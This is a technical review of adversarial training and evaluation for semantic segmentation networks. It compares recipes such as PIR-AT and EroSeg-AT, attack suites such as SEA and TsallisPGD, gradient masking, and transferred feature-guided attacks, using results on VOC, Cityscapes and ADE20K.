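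On Cityscapes, the PSPNet trained on half-perturbed batches scored 61.9 mIoU on clean images and 0.04 under attack. The one trained on fully perturbed batches scored 16.4 under attack, but only 32.7 on clean images. On VOC, switching from half-perturbed to fully perturbed batches raised the score under attack from 0.06 to 5.4 and lowered the clean score from 66.7 to 24.3. In these experiments, keeping half of each batch clean preserved accuracy on ordinary images but left the network with practically no robustness.

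Halmosi and Jelasity had earlier identified training only on perturbed images as the key design decision. They suspect that half-clean batches lead to gradient obfuscation, in which a network's gradients no longer help a weak attack find harmful perturbations, even though these still exist close to the original image. A network could then perform well against the three-step attack used in training without becoming robust. Nobody in these studies tested shares of perturbed images between 50% and 100%, so there may be a better compromise. Halmosi and colleagues say such shares would be worth testing, but that they lacked the resources for a wider study.

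### Starting from a robust encoder

Developers usually initialise segmentation encoders with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These classifiers are accurate but not robust. Croce and colleagues replaced them with adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and called the method PIR-AT. The decoder still starts from random weights. Training uses PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with a budget of 4/255, two or five steps, and no clean images in the batch.

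Their main ablation used VOC and a UPerNet, another common segmentation design, with a small convolutional encoder, ConvNeXt-T. The table gives mIoU under their suite of attacks. The cost column is the number of epochs (passes through the training set) times $k+1$, compared with 50 epochs of normal training.

| Encoder at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
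| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3× | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3× | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18× | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6× | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6× | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36× | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, whether the network becomes robust depends on the encoder it starts from. The network that started from an ordinary encoder scored 77.4 on clean images, about the same as one without any adversarial training (77.2), and 0.1 under attack. All its training images were perturbed, so leaving out clean images is not enough by itself to make a network robust. The training attack probably had too few steps to correct its direction. Its step size was large enough to use the whole budget, since two steps of 0.01 can move a colour value past the limit of 4/255 (about 0.016).

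Training with more attack steps or for more epochs can make up for starting from an ordinary encoder. Using five steps, with no other change, raised the score at 4/255 to 59.0, and 300 epochs of two-step training raised it to 59.6. With both changes, the ordinary encoder scored 64.8, against 64.9 for the robust one, and was slightly ahead at 8/255. So on VOC the robust encoder seems to save training time without clearly raising the best achievable score. It cuts training time by a factor of six, not counting the time needed to make the encoder robust. Croce and colleagues could ignore that time because they already had a robust encoder from their earlier work on ImageNet classifiers.

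The results at 4/255 also understate the benefit of the extra steps. From a robust initialisation, going from two steps to five added only about 4 points at 4/255, the budget used in training, but almost 14 at 8/255.

Results were similar on ADE20K, a harder dataset with 150 classes. With two steps and 128 epochs, the same type of network scored 0.0 at 4/255 from an ordinary start and 15.1 from a robust one. With five steps, the scores were 12.8 and 17.2. With a robust start, 32 epochs were enough to score 13.7, which beat the ordinary start in a quarter of the training time. Segmenter, a transformer, also did better from a robust start, scoring 14.9 against 11.1 after 128 epochs of five-step training.

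Croce and colleagues don't go far into why initialisation matters so much. One likely reason is that their VOC training set has 8,498 images while ImageNet has more than a million, so an encoder can learn stable features from ImageNet that it would struggle to learn from VOC alone. The robust ConvNeXt-T is less accurate than the ordinary one on clean ImageNet images (72.7% against 80.9%), but after five-step training for 50 epochs, it still produced the better segmentation network on clean images.

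The PIR-AT results also show that training only on perturbed images doesn't have to ruin clean accuracy. Even with the older ResNet-50 encoder, a PSPNet trained with PIR-AT had a clean score of 68.9 on VOC, compared with the 24.3 that Halmosi and colleagues measured for their fully perturbed PGD-AT network. We can't tell what caused the gap, because PIR-AT used a robust encoder, five steps instead of three, and half the perturbation budget, and the two groups also prepared their test images differently.

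### From uncertain pixels to confident ones

More recent methods have gone back to improving the attack used in training. *RP-PGD* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mixes clean images with images perturbed by an attack that treats different regions separately and uses class prototypes. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces EroSeg, an attack based on the network's confidence, meaning the highest class probability at each pixel.

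EroSeg begins with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. Many of these are near object boundaries or in areas of complicated texture. At each iteration $t$ the threshold rises:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8,\ \beta = 0.8$$

It reaches 0.91 after one iteration, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three, so the attack gradually includes pixels the network is more certain about. The loss also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. Song and colleagues reason that a segmentation network uses context to correct isolated errors, and that an attack should first cause errors in the weak pixels and then let those errors spread to the stable pixels around them. However, the formula doesn't include distance, so any spread across the image happens because uncertain pixels tend to lie along the edges of confident regions.

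EroSeg-AT adds the loss on the clean image to the loss on the perturbed one. Song and colleagues compared it with four other recipes on PSPNet and DeepLabv3, using VOC and Cityscapes, and tested every network against 10-iteration PGD, 20-iteration PGD and an older attack, CW. The table shows their results averaged over both networks and both datasets. Scores under attack are also averaged over the three attacks.

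| Training attack | Clean, 3 steps | Attacked, 3 steps | Clean, 7 steps | Attacked, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 59.2 | 28.5 | 54.6 | 31.5 |
| SegPGD | 60.3 | 27.8 | 53.7 | 30.1 |
| CosPGD | 60.3 | 28.6 | 53.3 | 31.7 |
| RP-PGD | 60.9 | 29.8 | 58.0 | 32.7 |
| EroSeg | 62.3 | 30.9 | 59.3 | 34.0 |

Song and colleagues report average scores of 30.86 and 34.00 for EroSeg-AT, against 28.65 and 31.53 for the average of the four existing methods they compared it with. Under attack, EroSeg-AT beat the best of those methods, RP-PGD-AT, by only 1.1 to 1.3 points, though it scored highest in every test. The improvement on clean images is clearer, especially over seven-step PGD-AT, which scored almost 5 points lower.

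Going from three steps to seven raised the score under attack by 2 to 3 points for every recipe, slightly more than switching from PGD to EroSeg did. It also roughly doubled training compute and lowered the clean score by 3 to 7 points.

These numbers should be confirmed with harder tests before anyone relies on them. Twenty iterations of PGD is a mild attack by current standards, and EroSeg-AT includes clean images in its training objective, as did the methods that scored near zero in Halmosi and colleagues' tests. Song and colleagues did not run an ensemble of strong attacks or include PIR-AT in their comparison.

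### Why better attacks haven't reliably made better training

Croce and colleagues saw no gain over cross-entropy when they used their improved attack losses in adversarial training, although a network might be expected to learn more from stronger attacks. They consider this unsurprising, and give the Jensen–Shannon divergence as their example. It measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label, and was often among their best attack losses.

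The difference lies in how strongly each loss acts on a pixel. If the network gives the correct class probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that class's logit has magnitude $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{1+p}{p}$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.137 |
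| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.023 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

The right-hand column is ideal for an attacker, because a pixel at 0.001 is already badly wrong and the attack can concentrate on pixels it might still flip. In training, however, that pixel is the network's worst mistake, and the same loss does almost nothing to correct it. A loss that masks out wrong pixels altogether, as another of Croce and colleagues' attacks does, would be even worse, because the network would never learn from its errors.

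That argument doesn't apply to SegPGD-AT or EroSeg-AT, which change only the attack and update the weights with ordinary cross-entropy. Results for these methods conflict. Gu and colleagues found that SegPGD-AT was better than PGD-AT, but in Song and colleagues' experiments it was worse in 19 of 24 comparisons under attack. Halmosi and colleagues found the two equally useless when half of each batch was clean. When every image was perturbed, however, SegPGD raised the Cityscapes PSPNet's mIoU under attack from 16.4 to 20.3 and its pixel accuracy from 51% to 70%. A better attack loss can therefore help, but apparently only when the rest of the training method is sound.

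Plain PGD may also have a training advantage that its critics overlook, because it keeps increasing the loss on pixels the model already misclassifies. This is wasted effort for an attacker, but it produces confident mistakes, which cross-entropy corrects most strongly. None of these studies tested this explanation.

### Training on output-guided examples only

PGD-AT, DDC-AT, SegPGD-AT, PIR-AT and EroSeg-AT all compute their perturbations from the network's class scores. Neither the attack objective nor the training loss includes a term for how far the vectors in a feature map move, so these methods don't directly train the network against feature displacement. PIR-AT's robust encoders don't change this, because their earlier adversarial training was for classification. RP-PGD may be a partial exception, because class prototypes are usually averages of feature vectors. Halmosi and Jelasity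 went further and trained one network on perturbations from a loss that combined the output error with the similarity of encoder features.

Output-guided adversarial training may leave a network vulnerable to feature-guided perturbations because it takes only a few steps along the gradient of the output loss, which explore very little of the ε-ball. Another objective could reach perturbations in the same ball with a higher pixel loss than training found. If training kept the true maximum loss over the ball low, the network would resist FSPGD as well as PGD at the same budget. PIR-AT networks also train at 4/255, while most of the feature-guided attacks use 8/255, so many of those perturbations fall outside the training ball.

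## How much robustness survives strong direct attacks

A network's score under one white-box attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, because a stronger attack may lower it. Stronger attacks have cut the scores of several adversarially trained networks from respectable to practically zero.

### Where cross-entropy spends its effort

A PGD step follows the sum of the gradients from all pixels, and the loss determines how much weight each pixel gets. Suppose an attack has flipped half the pixels, and the network now gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 at those pixels and 0.9 at the rest. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude 0.99 for a flipped pixel and 0.10 for a correct one. The pixels the attacker still has to flip therefore get only about 9% of the total weight, and a tester who relies on this attack may wrongly conclude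 that the network is robust.

Croce and colleagues address this with masked cross-entropy, which ignores pixels that are already wrong:

$$L_{MCE}(u,y) = \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k u_k = y\right]\cdot L_{CE}(u,y)$$

Here $u$ is the vector of logits at a pixel, and the first factor is 1 if the network labels the pixel correctly and 0 otherwise. In the example, the correctly labelled pixels now get all the weight. But flipped pixels may return to the correct label, so the attack can oscillate.

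As a compromise, the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the correct pixels about 60% of the weight in the example but still counts pixels that have only just flipped. It tended to work better than masking at small budgets, and worse at larger ones. Croce and colleagues suspect that flipped pixels stay close to the decision boundary when the budget is small, so an attack still needs to account for them.

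A third loss targets mIoU. An attack on a single image can't optimise mIoU directly, because evaluators pool the pixel counts over the whole test set. But false positives can only lower a class's IoU, so

$$\text{IoU}_s \le \frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FN_s} = \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

where $N_s$ is the number of pixels that belong to class $s$. The attack can lower this ceiling by dividing each pixel's masked loss by $N_s$, which it estimates from the training images. In a label map with 96 road pixels and 4 pedestrian pixels, one pedestrian pixel then counts as much as 24 road pixels.

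### How SEA combines the attacks

SEA, the suite that Croce and colleagues built from these losses, runs 300 iterations with each loss, starting with a larger budget than the test permits. For a test at 8/255, it runs 90 iterations at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and the last 120 at 8/255, and projects the image into the smaller ball at each change. In almost every case, this worked better than running all 300 iterations at the final budget, with or without restarts.

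To measure worst-case pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. That doesn't work for mIoU, which is computed from counts pooled across images, so the choice for one image changes the counts used for the whole set. SEA instead starts with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU overall. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the pooled score. After five to ten rounds, further switches usually don't lower the score. The final combination is damaging, but not necessarily the worst possible.

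Choosing the most damaging loss for each image makes the ensemble attack clearly stronger than any single loss. Against a PIR-AT network (a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T encoder) on VOC at 8/255, the best single losses reduced accuracy to 73.9% and mIoU to 38.4, while the ensemble reduced them to 71.7% and 34.6. Raising the number of iterations from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points, so running the same losses for longer would probably not change much.

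### Scores under SEA

The DDC-AT PSPNet on VOC kept 0.2% pixel accuracy and 0.1 mIoU under attack at 2/255, about a quarter of the perturbation budget used in its training. CosPGD left it with 7.1% accuracy using the same number of iterations.

PIR-AT networks did much better. Each cell in the table gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU, as Croce and colleagues measured them.

| Budget | VOC, PSPNet, ResNet-50 | VOC, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | VOC, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | ADE20K, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | ADE20K, Segmenter, ViT-S |
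|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.6 / 68.9 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 93.1 / 76.6 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 69.1 / 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 81.5 / 47.7 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 89.1 / 66.0 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 55.3 / 14.9 |
| 8/255 | 50.6 / 11.2 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 71.0 / 36.4 | 26.4 / 4.9 | 33.3 / 5.4 |
| 12/255 | 12.9 / 1.4 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 27.6 / 6.2 | 3.1 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

At 8/255, ConvNeXt-T has the highest accuracy and the larger ConvNeXt-S has the highest mIoU. Robustness drops quickly beyond the training budget of 4/255. ConvNeXt-T keeps 86% of its clean mIoU at 4/255, 46% at 8/255 and 7% at 12/255. On ADE20K, little robustness remains at 8/255.

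Even these scores are far above normal. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluated 76 trained segmentation networks with 20 iterations of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. At 8/255, almost all the networks failed completely, and the attacks were too strong to reveal differences between designs.

### Ten attacks on the older recipes

Halmosi and colleagues put together a broader set of ten attacks. Four came from an earlier version of SEA, and two were their own variants of PGD that use Adam, an optimiser common in network training. The other four look for the smallest perturbation that does a given amount of damage, and Halmosi and colleagues clipped the results to 8/255. All ten work on the network's output.

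They tested twelve networks trained with DDC-AT, PGD-AT or SegPGD-AT on batches that were half clean images. None kept more than 0.51% accuracy or 0.06 mIoU. The training helped, but too little to matter in practice. The DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT networks resisted perturbations of up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for ordinary networks, and both are smaller than one step of an 8-bit image. Matyasko and colleagues found much the same for a DDC-AT network on VOC. Under their attack, it kept 28.1% accuracy at 0.5/255, compared with 4.3% for an ordinary PSPNet, but only 2.3% at 1/255.

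The PSPNet trained with PGD-AT on only perturbed images scored 5.4 mIoU on VOC under attack, down from 24.3 on clean images. Even 5.4 overstates its robustness, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set. Labelling every pixel as background would score 74% accuracy and, averaged over 21 classes, about 3.5 mIoU. On object pixels alone, the network's accuracy was 40.6% without an attack and 8.2% under attack.

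The two PIR-AT networks in the study withstood the attacks. The ConvNeXt-T version kept 71.8% accuracy and 32.8 mIoU, close to its scores under SEA, although the two groups prepared the images differently and used partly different attacks. Its accuracy is slightly below that of the blank map, which shows that pixel accuracy is a poor measure of robustness on VOC. The network's robustness is real, though, because it still labelled 53.0% of object pixels correctly.

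### Large objects survive, small ones disappear

Pooled mIoU can hide the loss of small objects. Suppose one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 500. An attack makes the model miss a tenth of the large bird and all of the small one. Pooling the pixels from both images gives an IoU of 9,000/10,500, or 0.86, for the class "bird". Averaging the IoUs of the two images gives 0.45, which better reflects the loss of one of the two birds.

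Halmosi and colleagues therefore also report image-wise mIoU, which is computed for each image and then averaged. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recommends using such scores alongside the pooled one for the same reason. The choice of metric changes the ranking of the robust networks on VOC.

| Network | Pooled mIoU, clean | Pooled mIoU, attacked | Image-wise mIoU, clean | Image-wise mIoU, attacked |
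|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIR-AT, UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | 73.5 | 32.7 | 75.1 | 12.9 |
| SegPGD-AT, PSPNet, all images perturbed | 23.3 | 5.9 | 36.1 | 13.3 |

Under attack, the PIR-AT network does more than five times as well as the other network on the pooled score, but no better on the image-wise score. Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to a size bias, in which the network becomes more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. Their example images fit this explanation, since the attacks delete small birds completely but leave much of a large bird.

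Size bias is probably not the whole explanation. One of the ten attacks left the PIR-AT network with 92.7% accuracy and a pooled mIoU of 70.4, both close to its clean scores, but reduced the image-wise score to 20.2. Lost objects can't account for a score that low, because an image with background and one kind of object still scores near 50 when the object is lost entirely, as long as the background is intact.

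Stray pixels could account for it. A class that appears in the prediction but not in the correct label map has an IoU of zero, which is included in the image's average. An image with IoUs of 0.95 for background and 0.85 for a bird scores 0.90, but three specks wrongly labelled "cat", "chair" and "sofa" would lower the score to 0.36. Both erased objects and harmless specks can therefore lower the image-wise score. Counting how many objects of each size survive would measure the bias more directly.

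### TsallisPGD and the importance of the search

The most recent of these attacks, TsallisPGD, replaces cross-entropy with a family of losses. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class at a pixel, then

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, this factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Lower values of $q$ shift the attack towards pixels that the model classifies correctly and confidently. Matyasko and colleagues show that a lower bound on the gradient's size peaks at $p = (1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.5 for $q=0$ and 0.75 for $q=-2$.

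No fixed $q$ was best across datasets, networks and budgets. TsallisPGD therefore raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it starts by targeting pixels the network classifies with fairly high confidence and ends with plain cross-entropy loss. Across 21 test settings, it had the best average rank of six attacks for both accuracy and mIoU. The table shows accuracy and mIoU for the PIR-AT UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T on VOC. The SEA row comes from Croce and colleagues' tests.

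| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 / 65.5 | 77.2 / 45.8 | 53.1 / 23.2 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 / 65.0 | 73.1 / 40.1 | 34.6 / 12.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.0 / 41.5 | 38.4 / 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.8 | 73.8 / 40.4 | 31.5 / 10.1 |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7 / 64.7 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 30.7 / 9.7 |
| Worst case over several fixed $q$ | 88.6 / 64.4 | 71.2 / 36.3 | 27.2 / 7.3 |
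| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

The choice of attack loss hardly matters at 4/255, but at 12/255, testing with cross-entropy would overstate accuracy by more than 20 points. TsallisPGD is the best single attack here, but it doesn't beat the ensembles. SEA's lead in mIoU probably comes from its class-balanced loss, which no other attack in the table uses.

Croce and colleagues measured 77.8% and 47.3 for CosPGD at 8/255, using plain PGD with a fixed step size. When Matyasko and colleagues gave every attack the adaptive step size and shrinking budget that SEA uses, CosPGD became about as strong as SEA's individual losses. Much of the original gap was therefore due to the search procedure. The loss matters too, because cross-entropy still did clearly worse with the same changes.

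PIR-AT's score at 8/255 has barely changed under these newer attacks, but EroSeg-AT has not yet been tested against comparable ones. When Song and colleagues increased PGD from 10 to 20 iterations, mIoU on VOC fell from 39.9 to 26.6 for their seven-step DeepLabv3 and from 32.7 to 21.9 for their PSPNet. Scores still falling this fast are poor estimates of the worst case. The paper also sets α, the usual symbol for step size, to 0.001. If the test attacks used that value, 20 steps could change a colour value by only about 5/255, so the attacks could not have used the full budget of 8/255 unless they started from a random point.

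### When the gradient misleads

All of these attacks depend on useful gradients, so they can fail under gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a study of an image classifier, calls gradient masking one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective at first but turns out to be broken.

Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian's sleeve has logits of 4.1 for "person" and 3.8 for "road". If the developer multiplies all the logits by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the gap between the two classes grows from 0.3 to 300. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of "person" then rounds to exactly 1, so the cross-entropy and its gradient are both 0. PGD gets no direction from this pixel, even though the same perturbation would flip its label with or without the scaling.

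Masking in real networks is usually less obvious. Halmosi and Jelasity found signs of it in networks trained on batches that were half clean. They used their feature-guided attack, CIRA, and CIRA+, which adds the output loss with equal weight. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes for PSPNets at a budget of 0.03, after 120 iterations of each attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD | CIRA | CIRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
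| Ordinary | 74.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 14.3 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| PGD-AT, half clean | 69.0 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 0.7 |
| PGD-AT, all perturbed | 42.5 | 11.3 | 35.1 | 13.8 |
| CIRA+ training, all perturbed | 54.9 | 11.0 | 25.7 | 12.3 |

Training on half clean and half perturbed images appears to give more robustness than training only on perturbed images when PGD is the only test. Under the hybrid attack, training only on perturbed images does better, perhaps because the feature loss provides a direction where the output loss has none. Attacks can also expose these networks' weakness without a feature loss. The ten output-guided attacks later reduced DDC-AT to 0.01 mIoU on Cityscapes.

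The network in the fourth row provides rare direct evidence on feature-guided attacks. It trained only on output-guided perturbations, yet it resisted CIRA much better than PGD, and better than the network trained on CIRA+ did. Output-guided training can therefore protect against at least one white-box feature attack. But CIRA acts only on the encoder's last layer, so the network might do worse against an attack whose loss uses the middle layers, such as FSPGD.

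Croce and colleagues warn that SEA may overrate defences that rely on gradient masking. AutoAttack, the standard suite for image classifiers, includes a black-box attack that needs no gradients. SEA has no such component because designing an efficient one for segmentation was an open problem. They add that masking is typically not an issue for adversarially trained networks, and they observed that larger budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero, as one would expect if the gradients are informative.

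*Keep It Real* (2025) used the same check on defences that compress an image before classifying it. With a large budget, 400 steps of PGD broke every model except one. Replacing that model's gradient with random noise gave comparable results, so its apparent robustness was due to masking. Failing this check is strong evidence of masking, but passing it is weaker evidence of robustness, because an attack whose gradient is good enough at 32/255 could still miss perturbations at 8/255.

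Adversarial training doesn't rule out gradient masking either. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found it in some runs of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training for classifiers. Adversarial examples for these networks were hard to find with PGD, and the networks' loss surfaces were jagged.

A black-box attack is a useful cross-check because it has less information than a white-box attack and so should never do more damage. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) identified masking in two classifier defences because black-box attacks damaged them more than AutoAttack's white-box evaluation did.

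*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such attack on segmentation models that needs only the predicted label map, and tested it on five networks. *SegPAR* (2026) describes a version that changes only a few pixels, and notes that such attacks have received little attention in segmentation. SEA includes neither kind of attack, so a defence that hides its gradients, as some image-cleaning steps do, could still score well against it.

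## Adversarially trained models under transferred feature-guided attacks

A transfer attacker can't run SEA on a network whose weights are secret, so a network that fails completely under direct attack might still withstand a transfer attack. Park and colleagues tested this by applying FSPGD perturbations to adversarially trained segmentation networks. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on FSPGD perturbations.

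### FSPGD against existing defences

The defended networks used either standard adversarial training or DDC-AT. With standard adversarial training, a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 73.53 mIoU on clean images, 69.25 under transferred PGD and 57.77 under FSPGD. With DDC-AT, the same type of network scored 74.00 on clean images and 66.13 under FSPGD. Under FSPGD, the two networks kept 79% and 89% of their clean scores, respectively.

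Undefended PSPNets with this encoder did far worse, falling from 80.22 to below 13 on VOC and from 64.62 to below 3 on Cityscapes when FSPGD used surrogates with a ResNet-101 encoder. So adversarial training on output-guided examples does protect against at least one transferred feature-guided attack, but less than a PGD test would suggest. FSPGD lowered the first network's score by 15.8 points, while PGD lowered it by only 4.3.

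Park and colleagues describe FSPGD's scores as consistently the lowest, but there are exceptions. On a defended DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 encoder, the output-guided attack PGD lowered the score to 62.27, while FSPGD lowered it only to 67.02. In some pairs, the surrogate and the target also have the same encoder. Park and colleagues avoided such pairs in their main experiments because perturbations transfer more easily between them. The RP-PGD scores listed for the ResNet-101 PSPNet are identical to the PGD scores, which looks like a copying error. These problems make the ranking of the attacks less trustworthy than the large gap between defended and undefended networks.

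### How a weak network can resist a transferred attack

DDC-AT scored 66.13 under transferred attack, although direct attacks reduced such networks to practically zero. The results are compatible because a direct attack succeeds if any harmful perturbation exists in the ε-ball and the attacker can find it, whereas a transferred attack succeeds only if a perturbation computed on the surrogate also harms the target.

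A simplified calculation makes the difference clearer. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and $g_S$ the gradient that the attacker computes on the surrogate. In a single small step, a white-box attacker moves every colour value by ε in the direction of $g_T$'s sign, and the target's loss rises by about $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_{T,i}|$. A transfer attacker has to use the signs of $g_S$ instead, and achieves only this share of the white-box effect:

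$$\frac{\sum_i g_{T,i}\,\text{sign}(g_{S,i})}{\sum_i |g_{T,i}|}$$

If the entries of $g_T$ are all about the same size, the share of the white-box effect that transfers equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is the fraction of colour values at which $g_S$ and $g_T$ have the same sign. The attacker gets half the white-box effect with 75% agreement, a fifth with 60%, and none with 50%. The target's own gradient can be equally large in all three cases. FSPGD computes $g_S$ from a loss on features, but the attack still damages the target only if $g_S$ agrees with $g_T$.

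Ordinary networks trained on the same photographs seem to share many harmful directions, since FSPGD transfers well between them. Adversarial training changes which directions harm the target. A three-step training attack probably finds the easiest directions, and the network learns to resist them. Attacks on an ordinary surrogate are likely to find the same ones. Other harmful directions remain, and an attack that runs for hundreds of iterations on the network itself finds them. If this explanation is right, DDC-AT makes a network different from the attacker's surrogate without making it robust. The scores fit this explanation, but confirming it would require comparing gradients or feature shifts in surrogates and defended targets.

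An ordinary surrogate can sometimes do more damage than FSPGD's results suggest. Song and colleagues tested SegTrans, an attack that keeps the output loss and blacks out parts of the image, on two adversarially trained DeepLabv3+ networks. One was trained on SegPGD examples and the other on examples from FGSM, a single-step attack. Both scored below 40 mIoU on VOC. Song and colleagues say the training weakened their attack only slightly, but undefended networks had scored between 13 and 18, so a score near 40 would be a substantial improvement. They say they can't explain why the attack gets past the defences.

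These figures show that a transferred attack can damage a defended network without using a feature loss. They don't show that SegTrans is the stronger attack, because its images contain more noise than PGD images and these targets differ from the ones in FSPGD's tests. Song and colleagues also tried pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights, but it barely changed the score under attack. With 70% of the weights gone, the network had lost much of its clean accuracy and still scored only 8.55 on perturbed images.

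### RP-PGD's attack on class prototypes

RP-PGD comes from the same group as GenSeg and combines an output loss with a feature loss. Zhang and colleagues divide the pixels into three regions. The True Region contains pixels the network has labelled correctly at every iteration so far, and the False Region contains pixels it already mislabelled on the clean image. The Boundary Region contains pixels the attack has flipped at some point, and they stay there even if the network later labels them correctly again.

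The region loss $L_R$ is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy in the three regions. At iteration $i$ of $N$, the weights are

$$\lambda_{\text{true}} = \frac{2N-i}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{i-1}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{false}} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

In a three-step attack, the True Region's weight falls from 5/6 to 1/2, the Boundary Region's rises from 0 to 1/3, and the False Region's stays at 1/6. Pixels in the False Region need little weight because they rarely return to the correct label. In a test on VOC, fewer than 1% did so during 100 iterations of PGD. SegPGD, by contrast, gives initially wrong pixels and newly flipped pixels the same weight.

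The feature loss uses class prototypes, which RP-PGD averages over the True Region only. This prototype loss, $L_P$, grows as the prototypes of different classes become more alike. The attack maximises

$$L_{RP} = \beta L_R + (1-\beta) L_P, \qquad \beta = 0.75$$

This feature loss rewards different changes from FSPGD's. In the toy example with two cars and a patch of road, the clean car prototype has a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the road. If both cars' features turn towards the road's, the similarity rises to 0.88, which RP-PGD rewards as long as the network still labels the cars correctly. If they turn in opposite directions, their average barely moves relative to the road and the similarity is 0.15. FSPGD's loss favours this second outcome for most of its schedule. A network that has learned to resist one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

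Zhang and colleagues measured the two parts separately in 100-iteration white-box attacks on VOC. Each cell in the table gives the mIoU after the attack.

| Attack loss | Undefended PSPNet | PGD-AT PSPNet | PGD-AT DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype loss only | 8.74 | 26.17 | 25.09 |
| Region loss only | 0.61 | 9.83 | 10.35 |
| Both | 0.48 | 7.69 | 8.30 |

The prototype loss is much weaker than the region loss by itself, but combining the two lowers the defended networks' scores by another 2 points. The prototype loss also works best when the prototypes are computed only from pixels that have not yet been flipped. When Zhang and colleagues included flipped pixels, the prototype loss alone left the defended PSPNet at 30.15. They attribute this to the features of flipped pixels, which no longer represent their class well.

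### When the attacker's surrogate is also adversarially trained

If a mismatch between surrogate and target protects a defended network, an attacker can try to remove the mismatch by choosing a surrogate with the same defence. Gu and colleagues tested this with output-guided attacks, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with RP-PGD. The surrogate was a PSPNet trained with PGD-AT, and the target was a DeepLabv3 trained with various recipes, all using three-step attacks. The test attacks ran for 100 iterations. The table shows the target's mIoU on VOC.

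| Target's training | PGD | SegPGD | RP-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 14.87 | 11.94 | 8.92 |
| PGD-AT | 15.98 | 12.38 | 8.73 |
| SegPGD-AT | 16.94 | 13.43 | 9.17 |
| RP-PGD-AT | not tested | 17.79 | 15.10 |

These scores are far below the 58 to 66 that the defended PSPNets scored against FSPGD. Even plain PGD reduced the DDC-AT network's score to below 15. The choice of surrogate seems to matter more than the choice between an output loss and a feature loss, although RP-PGD lowered every score further. RP-PGD also weights the pixels differently from SegPGD, so it is hard to say how much of the extra damage comes from the prototypes.

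The attacker loses very little by using a surrogate here. A direct RP-PGD attack reduced the PGD-AT DeepLabv3's score to 8.30, and a transferred one reduced it to 8.73. With PGD, the transferred perturbations did more damage than the direct ones. Zhang and colleagues list direct scores of 16.91 for PGD-AT and 18.07 for DDC-AT, both higher than the transfer scores in the table. That points to gradient masking, which is consistent with the near-zero scores that Halmosi and colleagues obtained with stronger direct attacks.

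Some of this success may come from the shared encoder. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-50 for both segmentation designs, and perturbations also transfer easily between undefended networks with the same encoder. Testing an adversarially trained surrogate against a target with a different encoder would separate the two explanations. Neither paper includes this test, and Park and colleagues did not try FSPGD with an adversarially trained surrogate.

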